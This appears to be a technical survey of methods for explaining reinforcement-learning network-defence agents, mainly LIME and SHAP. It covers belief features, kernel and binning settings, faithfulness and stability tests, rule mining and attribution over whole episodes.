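| Starting belief | Observation | Benign | Probing | Attack | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Normal traffic | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| All equal | Burst anomaly | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
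| All equal | Sustained anomaly | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| All equal | Masked low-rate anomaly | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 90% benign, the rest equal | Burst anomaly | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The same burst produces a belief in probing of 0.53 in one situation and 0.14 in another, because the belief summarises earlier observations, which differ between the two. The defender's last action also affects the belief, as it does the access bits in CAGE Challenge 2.

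Derived features also make the features they are computed from look less important. Suppose a burst of traffic raises the probability of Throttle by 0.05 directly and by another 0.30 through the agent's belief that probing is under way. LIME changes the traffic feature without updating the belief, so it attributes only 0.05 to the burst and the other 0.30 to the belief. An analyst might conclude that traffic has little effect on the agent's decision, even though the burst caused the full 0.35 increase.

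Another difficulty is that the four beliefs must add up to 1. If belief in probing falls from 0.53 to 0.10 and nothing else changes, the total is only 0.57, which never occurred in training. In a valid input, the missing 0.43 has to go to the other intents, and the result can reverse depending on which ones receive it. The simulation's damage and cost figures show this. Each entry below is the immediate damage plus the cost of the action.

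| True intent | Monitor | Alert | Throttle | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probing | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Attack | 8.00 | 5.55 | 3.10 | 1.20 |
| Evasion | 5.00 | 4.05 | 2.60 | 1.70 |

Moving 0.1 of belief from benign to evasion makes Monitor less attractive, because it raises the expected cost of Monitor by 0.5 and that of Isolate by only 0.15. Moving the same 0.1 from attack to evasion makes Monitor more attractive, because it lowers the expected cost of Monitor by 0.3 and raises that of Isolate by 0.05. The effect of belief in evasion therefore depends on which other belief falls, and the finding that it counts against Monitor is incomplete without that information.

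The coefficients themselves are also ambiguous. Write b for a belief, and take a policy whose probability of Throttle is

$$0.2 + 0.5\,b_{\text{probing}} + 0.5\,b_{\text{attack}}$$

Because the beliefs add up to 1, this equals

$$0.7 - 0.5\,b_{\text{benign}} - 0.5\,b_{\text{evasion}}$$

for every valid input. Belief in probing has a coefficient of +0.5 in the first formula and 0 in the second. If LIME changes the beliefs independently, the network's responses to impossible totals decide between the two formulas. The difference between two coefficients doesn't have this problem. In both formulas, the coefficient for probing is 0.5 higher than the one for benign, so shifting 0.1 of belief from benign to probing raises the probability of Throttle by 0.05.

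An analyst who has only the policy network can report these differences and perturb the beliefs by moving probability from one intent to another. An analyst with access to the whole defender would do better to change the traffic and recompute the beliefs before each query. LIME's coefficients then describe how the observed traffic affected the action, including its effect through the beliefs. To explain the effect of earlier traffic too, the analyst would have to change past observations and rerun the belief update from that point.

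### Explaining the classifier instead of the agent

*Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (Haider, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for networked medical devices. A neural network classifies each window of traffic as normal or as one of several attacks, and a second model produces an anomaly score. A PPO agent then decides whether to allow the traffic, isolate the device or redirect the traffic to a honeypot, a decoy system that records what attackers do.

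LIME explains only the classifier, despite the promise in the introduction of evidence for "each classification and response decision". It is applied to one example from each of two public datasets, with 5,000 perturbed samples per example. In the first example, long flow duration (coefficient +0.210) is the main reason for labelling traffic as an NTP amplification attack, which floods a victim with replies from time servers. The surrogate's R² for this example is 0.947. In the second, the DNS query type (+0.224) and connection state (+0.197) are the main reasons for detecting a scan.

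These explanations are plausible, but they don't cover the response. The PPO agent never receives flow duration or DNS query type. It receives seven numbers:

- the classifier's highest class probability
- the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures the classifier's uncertainty
- the standard deviation of the class probabilities
- the anomaly score
- whether the classifier chose "normal"
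- the amount of data at that hospital
- the share of normal traffic

No part of the analysis shows how these affect the choice between isolating a device and redirecting its traffic.

That choice needs an explanation more than the classifier does. For an attack, the agent receives a reward of 1 for isolating and 1.5 for redirecting, while either action brings a penalty of 0.5 if the traffic is normal. An agent that maximised this reward would therefore never isolate anything. The classifier is over 99.6% accurate on both datasets, yet only about half of the traffic the agent sent to the honeypot was malicious. The agent trained on equal numbers of attack and normal windows. If Haider and colleagues measured the honeypot's precision on the same mix, redirecting traffic at random would have done about as well.

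A hospital that read only the LIME results could easily be misled, because LIME could give a sensible explanation of the label even when the response was nearly random. Applying LIME to the PPO network's seven inputs might show whether the agent ignores the classifier. Any explanation of a system like this should name the component it covers and that component's inputs and output. Q-BIRD has the opposite gap, since LIME explains the step from belief to action but not the step from traffic to belief.

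### How much evidence there is

Four studies clearly applied LIME to a security agent's policy, including *Unveiling the Black Box*, which explained an agent's dominant action at two points in training. Two of the four come from the same research group and use the same simulator and method. There don't seem to be any such studies of penetration-testing agents.

Neither the two CAGE studies nor the Q-BIRD paper report how well the surrogate fitted the policy or whether a second run gave the same weights. Q-BIRD's researchers compared LIME with other methods, including SHAP. But SHAP as they used it, like LIME, queries the policy on altered inputs that can break the rule that beliefs add up to 1, so its agreement with LIME is not independent confirmation. The reward curves in the CAGE studies are a better check, although they test the researchers' conclusion and not the individual weights.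 None of the three studies tested whether explanations help security staff. This gap is common in the wider field, where Hickling and colleagues found that only a few of the 59 papers they reviewed had surveyed people about the explanations.

Researchers tend to check whether an explanation matches what an expert would expect. This can catch some mistakes. For example, if LIME had found that belief in an attack favoured Monitor, they would have had good reason to look for a bug in the agent or in their use of LIME. But a match is much weaker evidence, because an explanation can look sensible and still misdescribe the policy.

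A correct and sensible-looking explanation can also describe a poor policy. Experts would probably approve of Q-BIRD answering suspected probing with Alert or Throttle, since both are milder than isolation. But the table of damage and costs suggests otherwise. If the defender is sure that the attacker is probing, isolating costs 0.80 immediately and throttling costs 0.90. If the only possibilities are benign and probing, the cheapest immediate action depends on the belief in probing:

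| Belief in probing | Cheapest immediate action |
|---|---|
| Below 6.25% | Monitor |
| 6.25% to 12.5% | Alert |
| 12.5% to 50% | Throttle |
| Above 50% | Isolate |

On immediate costs alone, a stronger belief that the attacker is probing should favour Throttle only up to a point, and beyond that it should count against Throttle. A single positive coefficient would hide this reversal. Throttling may still be the better choice in the long run, because a probing attacker in this simulation turns evasive with probability 0.30 under strong defensive pressure and only 0.05 under weak pressure. Checking this would require running the simulator with both responses and comparing the total damage.

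## Testing whether an attribution is faithful and stable

LIME returns a list of coefficients whether or not they describe the policy, and a second run might return a different list. An analyst can test for both problems without looking inside the policy network, and most tests require only more queries to it.

### Scoring the surrogate on new states

The Python package reports a weighted R² for the same perturbed states it used to fit the surrogate. This score is too generous, because the regression chose its coefficients to suit those states. A fairer test draws a second batch of perturbed states, queries the policy on them and computes

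$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z w(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2}{\sum_z w(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

where f̄ is the weighted average of the policy's outputs in the new batch. A score of 1 means that the surrogate matches the policy perfectly. At 0 it does no better than always predicting the average, and below 0 it does worse.

Testing the surrogate on new states matters most when the kernel is narrow. Suppose 100 copies carry nearly all the weight, in equal shares, and the surrogate has 52 coefficients and no ridge penalty. The surrogate would reach an R² of about 52/99 = 0.53 on those copies even if the policy's outputs were random numbers.

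A high R² on new states shows that the surrogate reproduces most of the variation in the policy's output around s, but individual coefficients can still be wrong. The three-feature surrogate described earlier scored above 0.9 while missing an interaction. R² can also be low when the surrogate is accurate. If the probability of Restore stays between 0.98 and 0.99 for every perturbed state, R² can be close to 0 even though no prediction is off by more than 0.01. The average error in probability and the error at s are therefore worth reporting too.

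The surrogate's error at the explained point is rarely zero. *Explaining the Explainer* proves that even for a linear model, the surrogate's output at that point generally differs from the model's, however many samples LIME uses. When features are binned, all observations in the same bins share one surrogate, so it can't match the policy's output for each of them when those outputs differ.

A related test uses real states instead of perturbed ones. The analyst finds logged observations that differ from s on only one or two hosts, and compares the surrogate's output with the policy's on each. If they agree, this shows that the surrogate also works in situations the defender actually meets. Perturbed states can't show this, even when they obey every written rule. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion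 Detection* that such a state can still be unlike anything in the data, or impossible to reconstruct from raw traffic.

The surrogate's agreement with the policy on real neighbouring observations should be reported separately for each action. If the policy chooses Monitor in 95 of 100 neighbouring observations and Restore in the other five, a surrogate that always predicts Monitor agrees 95% of the time but misses every Restore.

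### Running LIME again

LIME draws its perturbed states at random, so the coefficients change a little from run to run. The usual measure of this is the Jaccard similarity between the sets of top-ranked features, A and B, from two runs:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of features in both sets}}{\text{number of features in at least one set}}$$

Suppose three runs on one observation give these top fives:

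| Run | Ranks 1 to 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enterprise2 activity, Enterprise2 access, Enterprise1 access | Operational server activity | User1 access |
| 2 | The same | Operational server activity | User3 access |
| 3 | The same | User3 access | Operational host activity |

Runs 1 and 2 share four out of six features, so J = 0.67. Runs 2 and 3 also score 0.67, while runs 1 and 3 share three out of seven and score 0.43. The first three features are the same in every run, so the analyst can report those and leave out the rest, even though the average score is only 0.59.

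The score also depends on how many features LIME can choose from. Two random sets of five from 52 features have an average similarity of 0.06. Two random sets of ten from 13 host columns average 0.63, so LIME runs on whole hosts could score 0.63 by chance. Jaccard similarity also ignores signs, so a feature with a coefficient of +0.2 in one run and −0.2 in the next counts as full agreement. Reporting the range of each coefficient as well is safer.

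Halving the noise in LIME's coefficients takes four times as many perturbed states. The noise is greatest when a feature's current value is rare, as an exploit on a particular server usually is. For example, if the surrogate is typically off by 0.1 and LIME uses 5,000 equally weighted states, the standard error of a coefficient is about 0.003 when half of the states keep the feature's current value, and 0.01 when only 2% do.

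Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of sampled states grows, so more queries can remove this form of instability. Their guarantee is hard to use when the width is below 1 and there are more than about ten features, because it then requires a huge number of states. *Green LIME* notes that separate runs can give conflicting results, depending on the width.

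Published repeatability figures depend heavily on how agreement is defined. *Extending XReason* (2025) ran SHAP and LIME twice on the same records from the CICIDS-2017 traffic dataset and reported 100% consistency for SHAP and 0% for LIME. It compared exact scores and rankings, which random sampling will almost never reproduce. Fixing LIME's random seed would have raised its consistency to 100% without making any explanation more accurate.

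El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on four traffic datasets, comparing only the top-ranked features. In six of the 12 combinations, standard LIME gave the same top features on every run. They then changed LIME to sample the protocol first and repair any state that broke a rule, such as a non-TCP flow with TCP flags. In the same six cases, the average similarity fell to 0.575, with individual scores from 0.39 to 0.86. Because sampling and repair changed together, the experiment can't show which caused the drop, but it does show that perfect repeatability can depend on how LIME makes its perturbed states.

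Passing a repeat test shows only that sampling noise is small, so a surrogate can easily pass even if it is too simple to match the agent's behavior. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that linear surrogates gave highly stable but oversimplified explanations, while more flexible surrogates fitted better but could vary more between runs.

### When settings make a feature disappear

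The sweep of kernel widths described earlier can reveal errors that LIME's settings cause and that repeated runs with the same settings can't reveal. A coefficient passes if it keeps its sign and roughly its size at every width.

LIME's attributions often change when the kernel width is varied. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on credit records for 1,000 people and found that a slight change in width could change LIME's coefficients considerably. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) varied both the width and the number of bins on simulated data. Narrower kernels recovered the known structure more clearly, but the paper notes that no widely accepted rule exists for choosing these settings when the structure is unknown.

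Theory explains some of these failures. *Explaining the Explainer* uses a ten-input model that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂, so the first two inputs matter equally. At a kernel width of 1, LIME's average coefficients for them are about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient becomes zero but the first does not.

That analysis weights states by their actual distance from s. The package counts changed bins instead, so for a linear model the width doesn't matter, but the bins still do. If the model multiplies feature j by λ, Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's coefficient with p bins is

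$$\beta_j = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b=1}^{p}\bigl(\mu_{\text{own}} - \mu_b\bigr)$$

where μ_b is the average value of the feature in bin b and μ_own is the average in the bin that contains the observation. The sum is zero whenever the observation's own bin has the same average as the other bins combined, whatever the size of λ. This is why changing four bins to five made every coefficient vanish in the example described earlier. Without binning the problem goes away: *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME then recovers the coefficients of a linear model, given enough samples centred on the observation. For alert counts and other continuous inputs, then, it makes sense to run LIME with four bins, with five and with none.

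A binary feature has no bins whose effects could cancel, but an interaction with another feature can still hide its effect. In the earlier example, a scan raises the probability of Restore by 0.2 if the attacker has access and lowers it by 0.3 otherwise. With three features and equally common values, the scan's coefficient is zero at a kernel width of 1.11. At the package's default of 1.30 it is −0.013, which most analysts would ignore. But removing the scan from the observation being explained lowers the probability by 0.2. If a coefficient crosses zero as the kernel width varies, the simplest remedy is to change that feature alone and query the policy.

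Two other theorems concern changes to the policy instead of the settings. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a small change in the model's output can change the coefficients only by a limited amount, but the change in output has to be small for every input LIME might use, including impossible ones. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if an explainer queries only states that obey a declared set of rules, any two models that agree on all those states get the same attribution from the same random draws, even if they differ on other states. Their theorem generalises the earlier example of the meaningless activity code 01.

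### Changing the features that LIME ranks first

If LIME has found the features behind a decision, changing them should change the action. The analyst replaces the top-ranked feature with another legal value, then the second as well, and so on, until the policy picks a different action. The analyst then repeats the test with features changed in random order, which should take more replacements if LIME's ranking is faithful.

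For example, the policy with five signs of compromise restores as long as at least two signs remain, so no single change affects its decision. Changing the signs one at a time switches the action at the fourth change. If the observation has 52 features and the other 47 have no effect, changing features in random order takes about 35 changes on average to switch the action. A ranking that switches it in only four has clearly identified features the policy uses. Other features might have changed the action too, so passing this test doesn't show that the list is complete.

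The replacement values have to be realistic. Many evaluations use each feature's average, which turns a bit that is on 3% of the time into 0.03, a value that no host ever reports. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used averages in this way, and measured how well attributions correlated with the resulting changes in a classifier's output. These are the mean correlations for a neural network across their four datasets:

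| Method | Standard version | Version with protocol rules |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT trace an output back through the network's layers, so they need access to its internals. Across all three kinds of classifier, LIME's correlation changed sign in five of 12 cases when the researchers added the protocol rules. It's hard to know whether to believe the results with the rules or without them. The averages can break these rules, so LIME's negative score may partly reflect the network's responses to impossible traffic.

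*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) tested the same four methods on 2,000 alerts. DeepLIFT had the highest faithfulness correlation, at 0.76, so LIME again did not come first. Both studies tested explanations of classifiers, so the order could differ for an agent's policy.

### A defender whose true inputs are known

All the tests so far compare LIME with a policy that nobody fully understands. An analyst can also write a simple defender by hand, run LIME on it and compare the results with the code. The rules might be:

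1. Restore Enterprise2 if it shows an exploit or privileged access.
2. Otherwise, set up a decoy on the operational server if someone has scanned it.
3. Otherwise, monitor.

This defender ignores the five user machines, so their coefficients should be close to zero. When it restores Enterprise2, the operational server's scan bits should also have no weight for Restore, because the second rule affects only the other two actions. The test should use the same background log, encoding, kernel width and number of samples as the real audit.

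The coefficients LIME gives to features the hand-written defender ignores also set a threshold. If they reach ±0.02 over many runs, a coefficient of 0.015 for the trained agent is no evidence that the agent uses that feature. Passing the test shows that this LIME set-up can recover rules like the hand-written ones, but a trained network may combine features in more complicated ways. The test is therefore more useful if some of the hand-written rules contain interactions between features, and if the input includes an unused alert that usually fires together with a used one.

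*Extending XReason* compared LIME and SHAP explanations of traffic classifiers with those from a formal method, which are provably correct. The average rank correlation with the formal method was 0.18 for LIME and 0.14 for SHAP, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. SHAP had been perfectly repeatable on the same dataset, so if the formal method is the right standard, SHAP gave much the same wrong ranking every time.

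El-Mahmoud and colleagues tried a weaker version of this test, altering known features of a traffic record and checking whether the explanation identified them. Standard LIME ranked an altered feature first in 6.4% of cases, and the version with protocol rules did so in 15.2%. The classifier may not have used the altered features, so low scores don't necessarily mean that LIME's explanations were wrong.

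None of these tests certifies a model from an untrusted source, because someone can build a model to mislead explainers that rely on perturbed inputs.

### What happened when defenders lost information

Foley and colleagues compared attributions with behaviour in CAGE Challenge 2, using SHAP and ablation instead of LIME. For each of three agents, they removed one kind of information at a time: the attacker's access to each host, the scans, or whether the defender's last action succeeded. The agents were a PPO agent trained against Meander and two agents trained against B-line, AK (53 bits) and SR (27 numbers).

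| Agent and attacker | Mean reward with all information | Without access | Without scans | Without last action's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against Meander | −17.71 | −781.23 | −44.70 | Not an input |
| AK against B-line | −14.43 | Much worse | Usually little change, but as low as −812 | −30.42 |
| SR against B-line | −12.95 | Much worse | Worst of the three | −40.6 |

The score of −781.23 is an average penalty of 7.8 per step. Root access on every machine and a Restore on every turn would together add a penalty of less than 7 per step, so the attacker must have disrupted the operational server repeatedly.

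SHAP ranked access first and scans second for all three agents, and the last action's success third for the two agents that received it. The ablation gave the same order for the PPO agent. It did not for the SR agent, whose performance fell most when the scans were removed, although Foley and colleagues describe the agreement as general. They note that scans had the widest spread of SHAP values for the SR agent, and this spread fits the ablation better than the ranking does.

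The two methods can disagree even when both are correct, because they measure different quantities. Let π′ be the policy after the information is removed, and J the expected total reward. A standard identity gives the change in reward:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_a \bigl(\pi'(a \mid s_t) - \pi(a \mid s_t)\bigr)\,Q^{\pi}(s_t,a)\right]$$

Here s_t must include both the true state of the network and what the agent observes. An attribution for an action's probability concerns only the difference π′ − π for one observation. The change in reward also depends on the value of each action and on which states the weakened agent later reaches.

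Suppose that removing the scans shifts 0.9 of the probability from a decoy to Monitor, and that the decoy would have earned 0.1 more reward, so the expected loss is 0.09. Suppose also that removing the access levels shifts 0.1 of the probability away from restoring a server, and that failing to restore it loses 50 in reward, so the expected loss is 5. Removing the scans then changes the action probabilities nine times as much as removing the access levels does, but removing the access levels loses about 55 times as much reward.

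The effect on later states can be even larger. Once the attacker holds a server, the defender sees observations that it rarely met in training, and it may handle them badly. Attributions computed on ordinary episodes would cover almost none of them. Roughly the reverse of the numerical example may have happened with the SR agent. A scan comes before an exploit, so a small change in how the agent responds to scans could decide whether the attack succeeds.

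The size of these losses also depends on what replaced the missing information, which Foley and colleagues don't specify in their account of the ablation. If they set the access bits to 0, the agent was receiving false reports that every host was clean. An agent retrained without those bits would probably do much better than −781.

Ablating a kind of information over whole episodes is a good way to test whether a defender depends on it. A better way to check LIME's ranking for one decision is to change features in the observation behind it and see whether the action changes.

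### Rules mined with LIME's help

Tappler and colleagues tested behaviour in another way, with a framework called LEGIBLE that looks for weaknesses in trained agents. LIME is one step in it:

1. Run the agent for 600 episodes and record what it observed and did.
2. Apply LIME to a sample of these decisions, and add up each feature's scores for taking or avoiding each action.
3. Mine if-then rules from the recorded decisions. The rule-learning algorithm picks conditions that separate the actions well and have high LIME totals. Keep the rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases.
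4. Generalise each rule by symmetry. "Don't go north if there is a wall to the north" also gives rules for east, south and west.
5. Force the agent to obey the generalised rules, and see whether its reward rises.

If a rule set raises the agent's reward, the agent had learned something useful in one situation but failed to apply it in similar ones. Tappler and colleagues tested this in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Depending on the task, between 5% and 16% of the rule sets raised the reward significantly. (The paper's text gives a range of 5% to 24%, but the 24% in its table belongs to a baseline that used random rules.) The significance test allows up to 5% false positives, so the lowest result could be due to chance.

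They then combined the rule sets that worked. This raised average reward in Pac-Man by between 20% and 52% without any retraining, while training the agents for twice as long changed it by between −6% and +2%. In the driving tasks, the smallest gain was at an intersection, where average reward rose from 11.5 to 12.7, and the largest was on a fast version of the highway task, where it rose from 48.1 to 193.8. That is an increase of about 300%, although the paper's text gives the largest gain as 273% in one place and 274% in another.

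These results are good evidence for the generalised rules but little evidence about LIME. None of the main experiments mined rules without LIME's scores, so the gains could be just as large without them. The accuracy filter would also remove many of the rules produced by misleading LIME scores. In three of the five driving tasks, random rules that copied only the lengths, signs and feature values of the mined rules revealed more weaknesses than the mined rules did.

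A rule that raises the reward describes what the agent should have done, not what it did, so a higher reward doesn't show that the attribution is faithful. One way to test LIME's contribution is to shuffle the LIME totals among the features before mining, then compare the accuracy and coverage of the resulting rules with those of the original rules.

LEGIBLE would have to be applied carefully to a computer network, where symmetries are less exact than in a maze. For example, a rule for Enterprise2 may be wrong for the other two enterprise servers, because B-line's route to the operational server runs through Enterprise2.

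### SHAP, model trees and computing time

SHAP's values add up to the difference between the output at s and the output for a baseline, but LIME's coefficients may not. In the three-feature Restore example, with a baseline in which every feature has changed, SHAP gives 0.6 to access, 0.2 to the scan and 0 to the last action's success. These add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 at s and 0.1 for the baseline. When two features interact, SHAP still splits the effect between them, so its values don't show the interaction.

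Exact Shapley values need the output for every combination of changed and unchanged features. For 52 bits that is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ combinations, so general-purpose SHAP software evaluates only a sample of them. With one column per host there are only 8,192 combinations, not many more than LIME's default of 5,000 queries. An analyst who explains whole hosts against a single baseline can therefore compute SHAP exactly and avoid sampling noise.

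A linear model tree splits the possible inputs into regions, as a decision tree does, and fits a separate linear formula in each region. It can therefore represent an interaction that a single linear surrogate misses, such as a scan that matters only when the attacker has access. The analyst builds one tree for the whole policy and reads each explanation from it.

In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) used linear model trees to approximate a PPO agent that docks a vessel using five control inputs. They chose trees because SHAP and LIME can be too slow for real-time use or explain only single decisions. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022) reports that a tree with 50 regions took 171 seconds to build, or 118 when the algorithm considered fewer features at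 each split. In that study, the researchers judged fidelity by the error in the tree's outputs, the resulting forces on the vessel, and the vessel's path when the tree was steering. In *Model tree methods for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents*, Gjærum, Lekkas and colleagues later found that ranking the input features using knowledge of the task made the trees more accurate and quicker to build.

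Docking has continuous controls, whereas a CAGE Challenge 2 defender chooses among 145 separate actions, so these trees might need many more regions to imitate it. A tree can also disagree with an attribution method. Kumar and Thing (2024) compared SHAP with TRUSTEE, which imitates a model with a decision tree, on four deep-learning intrusion detectors and found that the explanations conflicted for most of the detectors. LIME and SHAP can also conflict. On one of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' datasets, the two methods' rankings for the same neural network had a correlation of −0.137. A conflict like this doesn't show which method is wrong, so the analyst still needs the tests above.

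Recent measurements on intrusion detectors show how much the time per explanation varies:

| Method | Model explained | Time per explanation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with protocol rules | Neural network and tree ensembles | 1.7 seconds | El-Mahmoud and colleagues |
| SHAP with protocol rules | Neural network and tree ensembles | 0.25 to 2.0 seconds | El-Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Integrated Gradients with protocol rules | Neural network | 0.055 seconds | El-Mahmoud and colleagues |
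| DeepLIFT with protocol rules | Neural network | 0.007 seconds | El-Mahmoud and colleagues |

The type of model can affect the run time of an explanation more than the method does. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, on 5,000 traffic records. It took 701 seconds for a random forest and 1.5 seconds for an XGBoost model. TreeSHAP doesn't work on neural networks, which most network defenders use.

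At 1.7 seconds per run, LIME could keep up with a defender that acts every five seconds, but it would have time for only two runs per decision. Testing stability with twenty runs would take 34 seconds per decision, or over nine hours for 1,000 decisions on one machine. The kernel sweep adds almost no time because it reuses the same queries.

Explaining only some decisions can save time. Tolay tested policies that pick the records most worth explaining. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and normal records, these policies cut computing time by 28% to 32% while still explaining about 90% of the attacks the detector had missed. The savings were much smaller when most of the traffic was malicious.

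## What explaining single decisions leaves out when an agent acts over time

A full episode in CAGE Challenge 2 can contain 100 decisions, and LIME explains them one at a time. Running it at every step with the default settings takes 500,000 queries and returns up to 1,000 coefficients. An analyst has to summarise them, and a careless summary can hide what the agent did.

### Combining explanations over an episode

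Averaging LIME coefficients across steps is meaningful only if they describe the same output at every step. If LIME explains whichever action the agent chose, the average might mix coefficients for Monitor at step 5 with coefficients for Restore at step 6. A better approach is to fix one output, such as the total probability of restoring any host, and explain it at every step, including steps where the agent did something else.

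Averaging a feature's coefficients over time can still hide its influence, because the average depends on how long each phase lasts. Suppose that during an intrusion, a scan of the operational server raises the probability that the agent places a decoy there by 0.5. During recovery, the same scan result lowers that probability by 0.5, because the agent restores the server instead. If each phase lasts 20 steps, the scan's average coefficient is 0, although the scan mattered at every step. If recovery lasts 60 steps and the intrusion 20, the average is −0.25, and if those lengths are swapped, it is +0.25.

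Averaging the absolute values gives 0.5 in all three cases, but it loses the direction of the effect, and sampling noise no longer cancels out. If each run has a noise of 0.01, a feature the policy ignores averages about 0.008 however long the episode lasts. Computing both averages helps. When the average of the absolute values is well above the noise and the ordinary average is close to zero, the feature's sign probably changed during the episode.

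Grouping decisions by attack phase avoids the cancellation if the phases are defined by events rather than step numbers. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, found that B-line gets from the user machines to the enterprise servers sooner than Meander, so the same step number can belong to different phases in two episodes. In a simulator, the analyst can read the phase from the true state, because the grouping happens after the episode and the agent never sees it. On a real network, someone has to reconstruct the attack timeline first.

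Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a different kind of summary, which shows a few decisions in full. Let W_ij be the coefficient of feature j in decision i. Their method gives each feature an importance I_j, and scores a set V of decisions by the total importance of the features that appear in it:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage}(V) = \sum_{j\,:\,W_{ij}\neq 0\ \text{for some}\ i\in V} I_j$$

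The analyst chooses how many decisions to read. The algorithm then repeatedly adds the decision that raises coverage most. This method guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Common features dominate this choice. A feature with a coefficient of 0.3 in 90 explanations has an importance of √27 ≈ 5.2, while one with a coefficient of 0.8 in a single explanation has an importance of only 0.9, even though that decision could have saved the operational server. The method also counts a feature as covered after one example. Once it has picked a decision from the intrusion that covers the scan feature, a recovery decision adds no further coverage of that feature, so the analyst might never see its coefficient change sign. Running the selection separately for each phase solves this problem.

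None of these summaries keeps the order of the decisions, and neither do LEGIBLE's summed scores.

### When the policy remembers earlier steps

Order matters most for agents with memory, such as Foley and colleagues' controller, which uses four time steps to identify the attacker. The simplest way to give a policy this memory is to stack the observations into one long input. Four 52-bit observations make a 208-bit input, and LIME can treat each bit at each step as a feature.

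A recurrent network instead keeps a list of numbers that it updates at every step. LIME can be applied to it in several ways, and the coefficients mean something different in each.

| What LIME changes | What a coefficient describes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The current observation, with the memory fixed | The effect of new information | Everything the agent had already stored |
| The numbers in the memory | The effect of a stored value | Which events produced that value |
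| Past observations, fed through the network again | The effect of an earlier reading | How that reading affected later ones |

The numbers in the memory usually have no names, so the second option is hard to interpret. Q-BIRD's belief features are an exception because each one refers to a possible intent.

Changing past observations can easily create a history that could not have happened. LIME might delete the scan of a host at step 1 but leave the exploit at step 2, although the attacker has to scan a host before exploiting it. The agent's own actions can cause a less obvious contradiction. Suppose the agent saw an exploit on Enterprise2 at step 2 and used Remove, which set the access level to "unknown" at step 3. If LIME deletes the exploit, the "unknown" remains, even though the agent would probably not have used Remove without seeing the exploit.

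Stacking also repeats information. If the attacker gains access to Enterprise2 at step 2 and keeps it, the access code appears at steps 2, 3 and 4. If any one copy is enough to produce the policy's output, changing a single copy would leave that output the same, so LIME with a very narrow kernel would give all three copies a coefficient of zero.

One remedy is to treat each host's whole four-step history as a single feature and draw its values from logged episodes. This keeps the events on each host in a possible order and reduces 208 features to 13. It doesn't preserve relations between hosts, and it can't show which of the four steps mattered.

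With a simulator, the analyst can go back to the earlier step, change the reading and let both the agent and the attacker continue from there. This measures something different from LIME, and the two can have opposite signs. For example, suppose an alert appears on Enterprise2 at step 2 and the probability of restoring it at step 4 is 0.8:

- If the analyst deletes the alert from the stacked input and leaves the rest alone, the probability falls to 0.7. The remembered alert therefore raises it by 0.1.
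- If the analyst deletes the alert and reruns the episode from step 2, the agent no longer sets up a decoy. The attacker gains root access, and the probability of Restore at step 4 rises to 0.95. Overall, the alert lowered the probability by 0.15.

Both answers are correct. The first describes how the policy used its memory at step 4, while the second includes everything the alert changed in between.

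### Influence on the action and influence on the outcome

If an agent sets up a decoy after a scan of the operational server, LIME can show that the scan made the agent more likely to choose the decoy, but not whether the decoy will stop an exploit on the next turn, delay a disruption ten turns later or achieve nothing. It also can't show how the decoy will change the agent's next observation.

Beechey and colleagues distinguish between explaining a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. LIME explains behaviour when it is applied to an action's probability and a prediction when it is applied to a Q-value, but neither use explains the outcome itself.

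Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the difference with an agent driving through a city. At one junction, the left and right turns lead to equally short routes. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, so the sign strongly influences the turn but doesn't affect the length of the journey.

To measure both kinds of influence, they hide some features of a state s and leave a set C visible. The agent then acts as it would on average in all the states that match what is visible:

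$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

Here p^π(s′ | s_C) is how often the agent is in state s′ when it sees the values s_C. A feature's influence on behaviour is its Shapley value for π_C(a | s), which is the average change in that probability when the feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. Its influence on outcomes is its Shapley value for the expected total reward when the agent follows π_C in state s and its normal policy everywhere else.

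With only one hidden feature, the calculation is a subtraction. Suppose a defender picks between two equally good decoys according to a flag that is on half the time. The defender also restores a server whenever it sees root access there, which happens in 10% of otherwise identical observations. Restoring a compromised server leads to a total reward of −4, and not restoring it leads to −40.

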